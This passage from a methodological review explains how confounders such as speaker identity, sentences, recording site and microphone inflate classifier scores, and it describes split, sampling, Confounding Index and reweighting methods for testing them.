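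Three of the four networks came close to 100% balanced accuracy on both disease tasks when windows of a few seconds were assigned at random to ten folds. When people were assigned to the folds instead, the smallest network had a median of 85.4% for Parkinson's disease and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task, where chance is 33%. The worst medians were 53.3% for Parkinson's and 43.2% for dementia. Scores also fell on the crossed task, but much less, and the medians for new people ranged from 47.6% to 54.7%, where chance is 25%.

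The tasks differ in more than their design, so the contrast is suggestive and not a controlled test. The held-out scores are also somewhat too high, because in this comparison Del Pup and colleagues deliberately followed a common practice and used the test fold to choose when to stop training. This practice changed which network looked best when they left out one person at a time. A large network looked best when they used the test person's data to choose when to stop, with a median of 100% for Parkinson's disease, but the smallest network was best when they used data from separate people.

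### Emotion recognition, where identity is not enough

In an October 2026 audit, Baah-Mensah and Owusu tested seven published emotion classifiers on three collections of acted speech, with test speakers who were also in the training data and with new ones. Accuracy was lower with new speakers in all 21 pairs of model and collection, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The table gives both accuracies in per cent and shows which models were trained on altered copies of the recordings (augmentation).

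| Model | Altered copies | RAVDESS, 24 actors | EMO-DB, 10 actors | SAVEE, 4 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Vision transformer on spectrograms | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
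| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |
| Same, with an LSTM layer | Yes | 83.1 → 41.0 | 91.7 → 55.4 | 84.4 → 24.8 |
| Same, with a GRU layer | Yes | 82.2 → 38.2 | 92.3 → 53.0 | 83.3 → 28.5 |

The actors in the acted-speech collections perform every emotion, so speaker and emotion are crossed. A program that recognised all 24 actors in RAVDESS perfectly, but used only the speaker's identity, would have to guess among eight emotions. Baah-Mensah and Owusu therefore cannot be literally right when they say the results prove that most published performance on acted speech comes from "speaker recognition, not emotion recognition". In the depression data, by contrast, recognising the person is enough to determine the label.

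Speaker overlap between training and test sets can still help in crossed data, because a model can learn how a particular actor sounds when angry, or that an actor's ordinary voice is high. This knowledge is about emotion, but it doesn't help the model with other speakers. Using it would be legitimate in a product that adapts to its owner.

The two conditions differed in more than speaker overlap. In the overlapping condition, Baah-Mensah and Owusu followed the original papers' practice, which put altered copies of test recordings in the training data for four of the seven models. They kept such copies out of training in the speaker-independent condition. (Elsewhere they describe augmentation as identical in both conditions, which does not fit this account.) The models with altered copies lost 29.2 to 63.1 points, 46 on average, and those without lost 6.9 to 31.4, 18 on average. The two groups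 of models differ in other ways too, so the 28-point difference cannot be attributed to the copies alone. But the losses of the models without copies are the better guide to the effect of overlapping speakers.

A fourth collection, EARS, strengthens the suspicion about copies. It has 107 speakers, seven emotions and 749 recordings, and since 107 × 7 = 749, each speaker apparently recorded each emotion once. If so, the training data contain no second recording of the test speaker in the same emotion, and recognising the voice would steer a model towards the labels of that speaker's other recordings, which are all wrong. EmoFormer still scored 80.4% when the training and test data shared speakers, compared with 49.6% when the test speakers were new. Altered copies of the test recordings in the training data would explain this much more easily than voice recognition would.

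The amount of training data changed too. On SAVEE, the speaker-independent models learn from only two speakers, while those in the overlapping condition learn from all four. Several of the speaker-independent models score only a little above 14.3%, the rate expected from guessing among seven emotions. These low scores may reflect the difficulty of learning emotion from two men more than what the models rely on when they have more speakers. The vision transformer's losses are small mainly because it had not learned much to begin with, so Baah-Mensah and Owusu advise reading each fall together with the starting score.

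Frozen wav2vec 2.0 kept the most accuracy when speakers were held out, including 93% of its accuracy on EMO-DB. It does encode speaker identity. In the depression study, Yeh and colleagues used it to pick the right one of 38 speakers 96% of the time. This counts against Baah-Mensah and Owusu's suggestion, which they say needs more testing, that its representations may be largely free of speaker identity. Wav2vec 2.0 may instead hold up because it also represents emotion in a form that carries over between people, so a small classifier on top relies less on speaker-specific information.

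### Sentences and sessions

In some collections, the words predict the label better than the voice does. In *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*, Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018) made a minor change to the data split of a popular emotion database, and accuracy fell by about 55 points. They concluded that the classifier had learned linguistic content instead of emotion.

In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) examined a collection in which people read sentences aloud under low, medium or high mental load. Its 1,800 recordings contained only 81 different sentences, and some sentences appeared more often with some loads than with others. The researchers built a predictor that uses no audio. It looks up which sentence the person read and predicts the load that most often accompanied that sentence in training. On the official test set, it reached a UAR of 0.57,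 where chance is 0.33.

They then divided the data again, so that no sentence was in both training and test. The look-up predictor necessarily fell to 0.33, because it had no entry for a new sentence. A classifier built on HuBERT, another network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, fell from 0.74 to 0.52, and an improved version of the system that had won a 2014 challenge on these data fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Both classifiers remained well above chance, so they had picked up something besides the sentence. Their scores fell even though the new split let speakers appear in both training and test, so speaker overlap is not always the main source of inflated scores. Here, knowing the speaker was little help because each speaker went through all three loads.

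Atmaja and Sasou (2022), in *Effect of different splitting criteria on the performance of speech emotion recognition*, compared the effects of speaker overlap and sentence overlap between training and test sets. Scores were highest when both speakers and sentences overlapped, lower with new speakers alone, lower again with new speakers and new sentences, and lowest with new sentences alone. A researcher who held out only speakers would therefore have missed the larger fall that came with new sentences. Atmaja and Sasou call it surprising that new sentences alone were harder than new sentences from new speakers, though the gap between these two conditions was smaller than the others. The test recordings differed from split to split, which may account for the order.

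Whether the words are a confounder depends on the purpose. In IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, Pešán and colleagues predicted one of four emotions from the scripted or improvised scenario alone and got a UAR of 0.62, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 for published systems that use the sound. Angry people say different things from happy ones, so a product may be right to use the words, but a researcher who claims to detect emotion in the tone of voice may not be.

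Recording sessions are a third kind of overlap, and sometimes a minor one. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, tried to identify the word or phrase a person was silently imagining. Within each person, they compared random folds with tests on a held-out session, run or block of trials. Random folds raised accuracy by only 0.016 on average across six combinations of dataset and features (range −0.019 to +0.040). Each person imagined all the words, so recognising the session would not reveal the word.

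However, even a small difference can be a large share of the accuracy above chance. The largest difference, 0.040, came from a collection in which chance is 0.25 and accuracy fell from 0.299 to 0.258. Pooling therefore accounted for more than four fifths of the accuracy above chance.

This tested new sessions from the same people. When Adeika and Osuagwu held out people, accuracy fell to about chance in every collection. In a collection of five imagined phrases, where chance is 0.20, the classifier scored 0.315 on an unseen block of the same person's trials, and its score was significantly above chance for all 15 participants. On a new person, it scored 0.206. When the classifier was trained on one person and tested on another, accuracy was not significantly above chance for any of 482 ordered pairs across the three collections, after correction for the number of tests. Identity cannot explain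 the loss, because it carries no information about the phrase. Something in the signal did distinguish the phrases, but differently in each person. Adeika and Osuagwu suspect muscle activity and do not count the result as evidence of imagined speech. A large fall in accuracy on held-out people is therefore compatible with a real pattern that differs from person to person.

### The dispute over held-out subjects

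In 2017, medical researchers debated what such drops in score mean. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues argue in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (2017) that the split should match how the classifier will be used. They would test a diagnostic classifier on new people, and a tool that follows known patients on later records of those same patients.

Saeb and colleagues give an example with four people. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Given ten records from each person, a random split allows perfect diagnosis, because nobody with Parkinson's disease walks at 0.4. When a whole person is held out, they put the accuracy at roughly 50%, since the slow healthy person and the fast patient break the rule that patients walk slowly. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest known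 speed would get all four wrong. Similarly, Del Pup and colleagues found scores close to zero for some held-out people in their EEG data, which they attribute to those people resembling others with a different label.

Saeb and colleagues also offer three kinds of evidence. The first is a set of smartphone recordings of 30 people doing six activities. With random folds, a random forest had an error of about 2%, however many people they included. With held-out people, the error was 27% when they included two people and 7 to 9% when they included all 30. This shows that held-out scores can be low merely because the classifier has learned from too few people. It does not show a classifier diagnosing people by recognising them, because each person did all six activities.

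Their simulation is more to the point, because in a simulation the true error is known. Each simulated feature is a sum:

feature = a × disease + b × person + c × record + d × noise

Disease is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, the person term is fixed for each individual, and the record term varies between measurements. Saeb and colleagues varied b and c, trained random forests, and compared the error estimated by holding out people and by random splitting with the error on ten newly generated people. Holding out people gave an estimate close to the true error, but random splitting gave one that was far too low, especially when there were few people and they differed greatly from each other.

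Finally, they reviewed 62 papers that used wearable sensors or smartphones for clinical prediction, 28 of which (45%) had split by record. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the ones that split by person. The papers address different problems, so the split may not account for the whole difference. The practice continued afterwards in neighbouring fields. Del Pup and colleagues cite a review of 63 deep-learning studies of EEG, of which only 27% unambiguously kept each person's data on one side of the split.

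Two of the paper's reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, had reservations, which *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) printed with a reply. Little's main objection is that splitting by person can violate cross-validation's assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution. This happens if each person's records form a separate cluster, whereas a random split would preserve the distribution. In one clinical data set, Little found that every person's values for a feature differed significantly from those of everyone else. Removing a person from the training data may then remove part of the pattern the classifier needs to learn, so that it underfits. The score would be low because of this gap in the training data, not because the classifier had relied on identity under a random split.

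Little adds that holding people out does not remove other confounders, such as a difference in age between patients and healthy people. The split might even mislead readers into thinking the result is sound. Little would rather find the confounder and fix it, and suggests running both kinds of split to see whether their results differ.

Saeb and colleagues answered that random splitting would let a program diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They accepted that a split by person is not conservative enough, mainly because researchers reuse the test data when they adjust their settings. But they disagreed that the mismatch between training and test data counts against such a split, since a future patient will also differ from everyone in the training data.

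Varoquaux's contribution explains why the two sides could both be right about the mathematics. Cross-validation estimates an expected error:

expected error = average over training sets of (average over new cases of the error on each case)

When the data contain a confounder Z, such as the person, "new cases" can mean records from new people or new records from known people. If the tool is for new people, the error must be averaged over Z as well, and each person's records must stay on one side of the split. If it is for a known person, the error is conditional on Z, and that person's records belong on both sides. Little's model treats every record as an independent draw from the same mixture of people, so it suits a tool that will be used on those people again, whereas the model of Saeb and colleagues suits a tool for new people. Varoquaux agreed with Little that changing the split measures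 the effect of a confounder without removing it, and that it can make a classifier underfit, but thought that in a clinical application the intended use should determine the split.

The size-matched depression data bear on only some of these claims, but they support Saeb and colleagues on the practical point. A clinic that relied on the overlapping test would expect a score of 97.65% and get something like 58.74% with new patients. The conditional reading has little use here, because it would mean diagnosing people whose label the clinic already had from the same interview.

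Both models had 5,117 training segments, which also answers the simplest form of the underfitting objection, that a split by person leaves too little to learn from. It does not answer a stronger form, in which a test speaker has an unusual kind of depression that nobody else in the collection shares. A model trained on half of that person's interview could recognise the condition in the other half without using identity as such, and a model trained without that person would miss it. In nested data, this explanation and speaker identity predict the same result, because a person's label never varies between recordings. Crossed data can distinguish the two, and in the imagined-speech results the personal pattern is the better explanation. The emotion audit cannot distinguish them, because the amount of training data, the number of speakers and the altered copies all changed together.

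The depression experiment does not address Little's warning about age. Yeh and colleagues did not balance the two groups of speakers by age, sex or anything else, so such a difference could still partly explain the 70.31% that their best model achieved on new people.

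## Building training and test sets with a mismatched confounder

A speaker-independent split leaves other confounders, such as age or the microphone, in place. To test for one of these, a researcher can change the association between the confounder and the label, P(Y|Z), between the training and test data. Landeiro and Culotta do this by choosing which of the existing cases go into each set, so their method needs a confounder that occurs with both labels.

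### The sampling scheme

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, introduced the scheme for a label and a confounder that each take the values 0 and 1. The researcher starts with a training pool and a separate test pool, and chooses a value b = P(Y=1|Z=1) for each. The researcher then draws cases from each pool without replacement, so that four conditions hold:

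- P_train(Y=1|Z=1) = b_train
- P_test(Y=1|Z=1) = b_test
- P_train(Y) = P_test(Y)
- P_train(Z) = P_test(Z)

If Y = 1 means "depressed" and Z = 1 means microphone A, the recordings in the microphone example have b = 0.9, and a test set with the association reversed has b = 0.1.

Choosing b separately for the training and test sets creates the mismatch. A classifier trained at b = 0.9 can then be scored at b = 0.1, and also at b = 0.9 as a control.

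Holding P(Y) fixed ensures that a change in accuracy isn't caused by a change in the mix of labels. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of depressed people and 75% of healthy ones, whatever the microphone. Its accuracy is 85% if half the people in the test set are depressed and 91% if 80% are.

P(Z) has to stay fixed for a similar reason. If microphone B is noisier, a classifier might be correct on 90% of recordings from A and 70% from B, whichever label they have. Its accuracy would fall from 80% to 74% if B's share of the test recordings rose from half to four fifths, even if microphone and depression were unrelated.

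Once P(Y) and P(Z) are fixed, b also determines the rate in the other stratum:

P(Y=1|Z=0) = (P(Y=1) − b × P(Z=1)) / P(Z=0)

If half the cases are positive and half have Z = 1, this equals 1 − b. The formula also limits b. If 20% of the people are depressed and each microphone was used for half the recordings, b cannot exceed 0.4, because at 0.4 every depressed person was recorded on microphone A.

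The researcher reaches the desired proportions by sampling recordings at random within each cell, which keeps the chosen recordings typical of their cell. The labels never change. Relabelling healthy people as depressed would also produce the desired proportions, but some of the labels would then be wrong. Each person's recordings still stay together, and the software of Tan and colleagues enforces this.

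### What a mismatch costs in data

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the scheme with 100 Twitter users, 25 in each combination of gender and city (New York or Los Angeles). The task is to infer the city from the tweets, and b is the proportion of men who live in New York.

For b = 0.3, 70% of the men must live in Los Angeles. Only 25 such men are available, so the set can include at most 25 / 0.7 = 35.7 men and as many women, about 71 people in all. For b = 0.9, the limit is 25 / 0.9 = 27.8 of each, or about 56 people. In general, a pool with n cases in each cell yields a set of at most

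2n / max(b, 1 − b)

cases. A stronger association therefore leaves fewer cases to train on. If a classifier trained on 56 people at b = 0.9 does worse than one trained on 100 at b = 0.5, the smaller training set may be the reason. To prevent this, the researcher has to cut all the training sets to the size of the smallest. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, used 2,000 clinical notes for training and 500 for testing in every condition.

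Building these sets leaves more recordings unused when the pool is already unbalanced. The 1,200 recordings in the microphone example include only about 120 conflicting cases. The group could put 60 of them in a reversed test set of 67 recordings, where they would make up 90% of the cases. The other 60 could go into a training set of 600 with the original 90:10 proportions. More than 500 aligned recordings would be left over.

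Researchers with small collections may be tempted to reuse cases. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to transcripts of people with and without dementia, with gender as the confounder. They kept dementia status and gender each balanced, and reversed the association between the two from training to test. Each condition used 480 transcripts for training, 120 for validation and 150 for testing. One of their two collections has only 290 transcripts, one per person, so filling all 750 places requires using each transcript 2.6 times on average.

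Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the duplicates weaken their findings. Repeated transcripts add no new information, and if copies of one transcript fall on both sides of the split, the same speaker appears in both the training and test sets. Their results still show the kind of error a reversal can expose. In one condition, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data. On the reversed test data, the false alarm rate among healthy people differed by 23 percentage points between the sexes.

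### Predicting accuracy at any mismatch

When both variables are balanced, b is the proportion of cases in which Y and Z have the same value, and 1 − b is the proportion in which they differ. The correlation between label and confounder is the difference between these proportions:

r = b − (1 − b) = 2b − 1

So b = 0.9 means a correlation of 0.8, b = 0.5 means none, and b = 0.1 means −0.8.

The accuracy of a trained classifier is also easy to calculate. On any test set, it is the average of the accuracies in the four cells, weighted by the share of cases in each:

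accuracy = sum over y and z of P_test(y, z) × accuracy in cell (y, z)

Suppose Z = 1 went mostly with Y = 1 in training. With balanced variables, each of the two aligned cells then holds b/2 of the test cases and each conflicting cell holds (1 − b)/2. If A_aligned and A_conflicting are the average accuracies in the two kinds of cell, the sum becomes

Acc(b) = b × A_aligned + (1 − b) × A_conflicting

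For a classifier that is right on 92% of aligned cases and 55% of conflicting ones, the formula gives:

| b in the test set | Correlation | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.55 | 0.59 |

The accuracies lie on a straight line whose slope is the accuracy on aligned cases minus the accuracy on conflicting cases, here 0.37. The microphone-only detector gets every aligned case right and every conflicting case wrong, so Acc(b) = b. The voice-only detector's accuracy is 0.90 for every b.

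A researcher therefore doesn't need to build a separate test set for each value of b. Measuring the four cell accuracies once, on all the available test cases, is enough to calculate the accuracy at every test mismatch, including mixes in which P(Y) or P(Z) changes. Only a change in the training mix requires a new classifier. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) similarly uses many different training mixes and balanced test data throughout.

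The calculation is only as precise as the accuracy estimates from the smallest cells. If the 55% comes from 20 conflicting cases, its standard error is 11 percentage points, and at b = 0.1 that estimate gets 90% of the weight.

The formula also assumes that P(X|Y,Z), the distribution of inputs within each cell, stays the same. *ProME* (2026), which proposes a training method for data with rare groups, describes the same situation, in which group proportions change but the distributions within groups do not. Random sampling within cells ensures this in an experiment, but it isn't guaranteed in a clinic. If a new hospital has patients with milder depression, or puts microphone A in an echoing room, the cell accuracies will change.

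Tan and colleagues measure the association by a ratio, α = P(Y=1|Z=1) / P(Y=1|Z=0), which equals b / (1 − b) when both variables are balanced. They trained text classifiers at log α = −0.6 (b = 0.2) and tested them at values from −1 to 1 (b from 0.09 to 0.91). Accuracy in the worst group was close to linear in log α, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 on three collections. The formula would predict something similar for overall accuracy, because log α is nearly linear in b over this range.

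Their choice of measure is harder to reconcile with the formula. If the groups were the four cells, the worst group's accuracy should hardly depend on the test mix, since resampling changes only the sizes of the cells. The groups are presumably larger, such as all the cases from one source.

Tan and colleagues suggest fitting this line before a classifier is deployed, then monitoring α in the incoming data to estimate how well the classifier is doing. Calculating α requires labels for those data, and with enough labels one could measure accuracy directly. The line is more useful when one can get the frequency of the condition at each source from other records, such as a hospital's own statistics.

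### Tweets, film reviews and parliamentary speeches

For the full experiment, Landeiro and Culotta collected tweets from 6,000 users, 1,500 in each cell. They represented each user by the set of words the user had written and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the city. They varied b from 0.1 to 0.9 in both the training and test data, with five random splits for each pair of values.

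They plot accuracy against the correlation difference, defined as the training correlation minus the test correlation. Training at b = 0.9 and testing at b = 0.1 gives a difference of 0.8 − (−0.8) = 1.6. One sentence in the 2018 article gives the sign the opposite meaning, and the 2016 paper subtracts the training correlation from the test correlation. As the mismatch grew, accuracy fell from 85% to 60%.

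The correlation difference is a convenient axis, but it combines different cases. A difference of 0.8 can come from training at b = 0.9 and testing at 0.5, or from training at 0.5 and testing at 0.1. In the second case, gender and city are unrelated in the training data, so words that only indicate gender don't help the classifier predict city. Averaging the two cases understates the harm done by training on confounded data. Only the extremes, ±1.6, come from a single kind of case, in which the correlation reverses between training and testing.

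The harm was much smaller on 50,000 film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones and the confounder was whether the film was a horror film. Landeiro and Culotta attribute this to the small number of horror films, about 18% of the total. The same value of b can produce very different amounts of confounding, depending on P(Z). If half the reviews are positive and 18% concern horror films, b = 0.9 gives a correlation of only 0.37, compared with 0.8 in the Twitter data.

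Landeiro and Culotta used these tests to evaluate back-door adjustment, a method borrowed from causal inference. It gives the classifier the confounder as an extra input during training. To classify a new case, it averages the predictions over the confounder's possible values:

P(y|x) = sum over z of P(y|x, z) × P(z)

In one Twitter condition, the adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. When training and test data matched, a strong version of it lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

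Landeiro and Culotta used the speeches of Canadian members of parliament to predict whether they were Liberals or Conservatives, with membership of the governing party as the confounder. The Liberals governed in the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives in the 39th, so the change of government reversed the correlation between being a Liberal and being in government from 1 to −1. The researchers trained on the 36th Parliament, added members of the 39th to the training set a few at a time, and tested on other members of the 39th.

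With only five members added, the best approach was to discard most of the old data and train on equal numbers from all four cells, which beat the other methods by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment overtook it after 58 had been added. Ordinary logistic regression was among the slowest to recover.

This example is more realistic than the Twitter experiment but harder to interpret. In the 36th Parliament, "Liberal" and "in government" describe the same people, so a classifier trained on that parliament alone cannot separate party from government status. Each parliament fills only two of the four cells, and the issues under debate may also have changed between parliaments. The reversal therefore may not be the only cause of the low initial accuracy.

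Natural shifts can also be gradual. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of members of the US Congress from tweets, training on late 2013 and testing on 2014 to 2016. The confounder was whether a tweet was about healthcare. The correlation difference ranged only from −0.1 to 0.4, but the F1 score of logistic regression fell from 0.785 with no shift to 0.64 at the upper end of that range. Back-door adjustment recovered about 8 of the 14 or 15 points lost. The remaining loss may be due to imperfect adjustment or other changes in what politicians wrote about.

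### Clinical notes pooled from several institutions

Hospitals often pool their records to get enough training data, and the source of a record can then become a confounder. Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance. They studied the detection of drug abuse in the social history sections of clinical notes from two sources:

| Source | Patients | Notes | Notes that mention drug abuse |
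|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Chronic pain | 2,528 | 41.1% |
| MIMIC-III, a public database | Intensive care | 1,877 | 19.8% |

The two groups of doctors write about different patients in different ways, so a classifier can easily learn which words reveal a note's source. Ding and colleagues believe that the difference in rates mostly reflects how the notes were selected, not how common drug abuse was. A classifier that learned to expect drug abuse in notes from Washington would then rely on an association that might not exist in practice.

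For training, they set the rates at 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, which gives α = 0.4 if MIMIC is Z = 1. In the test data, they varied α between 0 and 10 and the proportion of notes from MIMIC between 10% and 90%. After they excluded combinations the pool could not supply, 1,287 conditions remained. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which emphasises performance on the positive class.

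With individual words as input, back-door adjustment beat ordinary logistic regression by 0.02 to 0.04 when more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, but did worse by 0.01 to 0.02 when more came from Washington. This is probably because an α below 0.4 strengthens the association in the training data, making the words that reveal the source even more useful, while an α above 1 reverses the association, so the same words mislead the classifier. A researcher who tested only lower values of α might conclude that relying on the source does no harm.

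In 2026, Tan and colleagues used the same approach to compare 18 training methods on drug abuse notes, hospital mortality and hate speech. They trained models with each method at b = 0.2 and tested them at b = 0.8. Ordinary training reached an average worst-group accuracy of 0.57. Discarding training cases until source and label were independent raised it to 0.65, and repeating cases from the smaller cells raised it to 0.64. None of the 15 more elaborate methods averaged more than 0.62.

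This comparison covers only one direction of shift, and Tan and colleagues recommend testing both. But it suggests that a researcher whose classifier fails a mismatch test should first retrain it on balanced data, if the conflicting cells are large enough.

### The Confounding Index

A test with one training mix shows how much the confounder harms performance at that strength of association. Ferrari and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the mix in a particular collection, so they could compare confounders. Their Confounding Index combines results from a series of training sets of the same size, in which the association ranges from none to complete.

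Let r be the training correlation, which Ferrari and colleagues call the bias. The researcher trains a classifier at each of several values of r from 0 to 1 and computes two AUCs for it. AUC_aligned uses only test cases from the two aligned cells, and AUC_conflicting only those from the two conflicting cells. The area between the two curves is

Φ = integral from r = 0 to r = 1 of [AUC_aligned(r) − AUC_conflicting(r)] dr

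The researcher then repeats everything with the opposite pairing of label and confounder in training, which gives a second area, Φ*. The index is the larger of the two:

CI = max(Φ, Φ*)

Φ and Φ* can differ if the label and the confounder affect the same features, because their effects may reinforce each other in one pairing and cancel out in the other.

For an invented example with three training sets, suppose the AUCs are:

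| Training correlation r | AUC, aligned | AUC, conflicting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Joining the differences with straight lines gives an area of 0.5 × (0 + 0.30)/2 + 0.5 × (0.30 + 0.66)/2 = 0.315. The difference at r = 0 is always about zero, so with steps of 0.5 even the worst possible confounder would give an area of at most 0.75. To correct for this, Ferrari and colleagues divide the area by one minus half the step, which gives Φ = 0.315 / 0.75 = 0.42. If Φ* were 0.38, the index would be 0.42.

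A value of 0 means the confounder has no effect, and a value near 1 means even a weak association in training completely misleads the classifier. As r increases, AUC_aligned must not fall and AUC_conflicting must not rise, apart from small random fluctuations. If only one of the two pairings meets its condition, the index is that pairing's area. If neither does, the index is undefined, and the researcher has probably failed to balance some other variable.

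Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to a logistic regression that uses brain-scan measurements to distinguish autistic people from others. The data came from 2,226 people at 40 sites. The index was 0.01 for handedness (with an error of 0.06), 0.43 for sex and 0.54 for site. They conclude that studies that excluded left-handed people may have discarded data needlessly, and that studies that ignored site took a serious risk.

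The index measures how easily a confounder can mislead a classifier, not how easily a classifier can detect the confounder. The same kind of classifier distinguished scans from two of the sites with an AUC of 0.99, but the index for site was only 0.54. The index also depends on how hard the main task is. In simulations, the same confounder had a lower index when the two classes were easier to distinguish.

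A high index doesn't mean a particular published classifier is confounded. If autistic and other participants are equally common at every site, site carries no information about the label. The index gives equal weight to every training correlation from 0 to 1, including strong ones that may never occur in practice. It is most useful for deciding which variables to balance before training. It also needs a lot of data, because every training set has to be balanced for all the other confounders. When Ferrari and colleagues calculated the index for sex, this requirement left them with about 150 of the 2,226 people.

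### Training on one stratum and testing on another

A researcher can also train on microphone A alone and test on microphone B. This tests whether what the classifier learned about voices carries over to a different microphone. It does not test whether the classifier uses the microphone as a cue, because a microphone that is the same in every training recording cannot help to predict the label. If the score on microphone B is poor, the classifier may have learned, for example, a threshold for high frequencies that only suits microphone A.

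Tan and colleagues also distinguish provenance shift from what they call domain generalization, in which the classifier is tested on a source that was not in the training data. A classifier could fail either test and pass the other.

The researcher also needs to balance the labels within each stratum. Most people on A are depressed and most on B are not, so without balancing, P(Y) would change greatly along with the microphone. Taking equal numbers of depressed and healthy people leaves at most 120 recordings from each microphone. The researcher should train on each microphone in turn and score each classifier on held-out recordings from both. Otherwise, a low score on B might only mean that B's recordings are harder to classify.

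The sampling scheme is most extreme when b = 1 in training and b = 0 in testing, as in the Canadian Parliament. The classifier is then trained only on aligned cases and tested only on conflicting ones. A low score is weak evidence against the learning method, because nothing in such training data distinguishes depression from microphone A. Including even a few conflicting cases in training makes the test fairer.

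### Several, many-valued and continuous confounders

With two confounders of two values each, the data have eight cells instead of four, and each further two-valued confounder doubles the number. Landeiro and Culotta used two confounders when predicting whether a Yelp review was positive. One experiment used the type of business (food or other) and its location (Scotland or Wisconsin), and another used the type of business and the reviewer's gender. Landeiro and Culotta varied the correlation of each confounder with the label, but could not build some of the combinations.

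Some combinations of associations between the label and the confounders are possible only if the confounders are related to each other, however much data there is. Suppose the label matches the first confounder in 90% of cases and is the opposite of the second in 90%. Both are then true in at least 80% of cases, and in those cases the two confounders have opposite values. Setting both associations may therefore also change how the confounders relate to each other.

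Controlling for the type of business improved the F1 score by up to 20% over ordinary logistic regression, but controlling for gender lowered it slightly. Landeiro and Culotta found that gender was hard to predict from the review text, with a classifier trained to do so reaching an F1 score of only 0.64. A variable can do little harm if the classifier cannot detect it in the input, even when it is strongly associated with the label.

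Tan and colleagues point out that when a confounder has many values, such as a patient's other illnesses, the rarest value limits the size of a balanced sample, and hundreds of rare values may leave almost no data.

For continuous variables, Ferrari and colleagues divided the range into bands, three years wide for age and 15 points wide for IQ, and compared two bands at a time. The index for age rose with the distance between the bands and exceeded 0.6 when they were 11 years apart, while an IQ difference of up to about 15 points had almost no effect. Such results can show how closely a researcher needs to match the groups. But the confounder can still be associated with diagnosis within a band. For example, the patients in a three-year band may still be older on average than the healthy people. Tan and colleagues regard continuous confounders as an open problem.

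The scheme also assumes that the recorded values of the confounder are correct. In the Twitter data, Landeiro and Culotta inferred gender from first names, which are sometimes misleading. They explain in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) that such errors make the measured correlation between label and confounder smaller than the true one. When a researcher instead samples by the faulty values, the true correlation is weaker than planned. If 15% of the recorded genders are wrong, regardless of gender or city, an intended correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.56. Accuracy then falls less than it would under the planned mismatch, so the classifier seems more robust than it is.

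## Matched test sets and scores within each stratum

A researcher can remove the association between confounder and label in the test data, rather than reverse it, by discarding cases or weighting them unequally. This gives a matched test set. The researcher can also leave the test set as it is and score each stratum or cell separately.

### Matching, subsampling and reweighting

The random test set in the microphone example has 90 people in each aligned cell and 10 in each conflicting cell. In exact matching, the researcher keeps equal numbers of depressed and healthy people within each stratum, choosing at random from the larger cell. That leaves 10 depressed and 10 healthy people on each microphone, or 40 people in all.

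Balanced subsampling makes all the cells the same size. Here it keeps the same 40 people as exact matching. But if 30 of the people on microphone B were depressed, exact matching would keep 30 pairs from B and 10 from A, while balanced subsampling would keep only 10 pairs from each. With many strata of different sizes, exact matching discards far fewer people, because balanced subsampling cuts every stratum to the size of the smallest.

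Reweighting keeps all 200 people but counts some of them more than others:

weight of a cell = target share of the cell / observed share of the cell

To make label and microphone independent without changing how common each is, every cell needs a target share of P(Y) × P(Z), which is 0.25 here. Each aligned cell holds 45% of the people, so each person in it gets a weight of 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56. Each conflicting cell holds 5%, so each person in it gets a weight of 0.25/0.05 = 5. Weighted accuracy is the weight of the correct answers divided by the total weight. The microphone-only detector is correct for the 180 people in the aligned cells, so it scores 180 × 0.25/0.45 = 100 out of 200, or 50%.

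The price is precision. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be about as informative:

effective n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 200² / (180 × 0.56² + 20 × 5²) = 72

The 200 people therefore give an effective sample size of about 72, assuming that the classifier is about equally accurate in each cell. That is still better than the 40 people left by matching, because the weighted score uses every aligned case. If only 2% of the people were conflicting cases, the effective size would drop to 16, and four people would carry half the total weight. Reweighting does not help with nested speakers, because the empty cells have no cases to weight.

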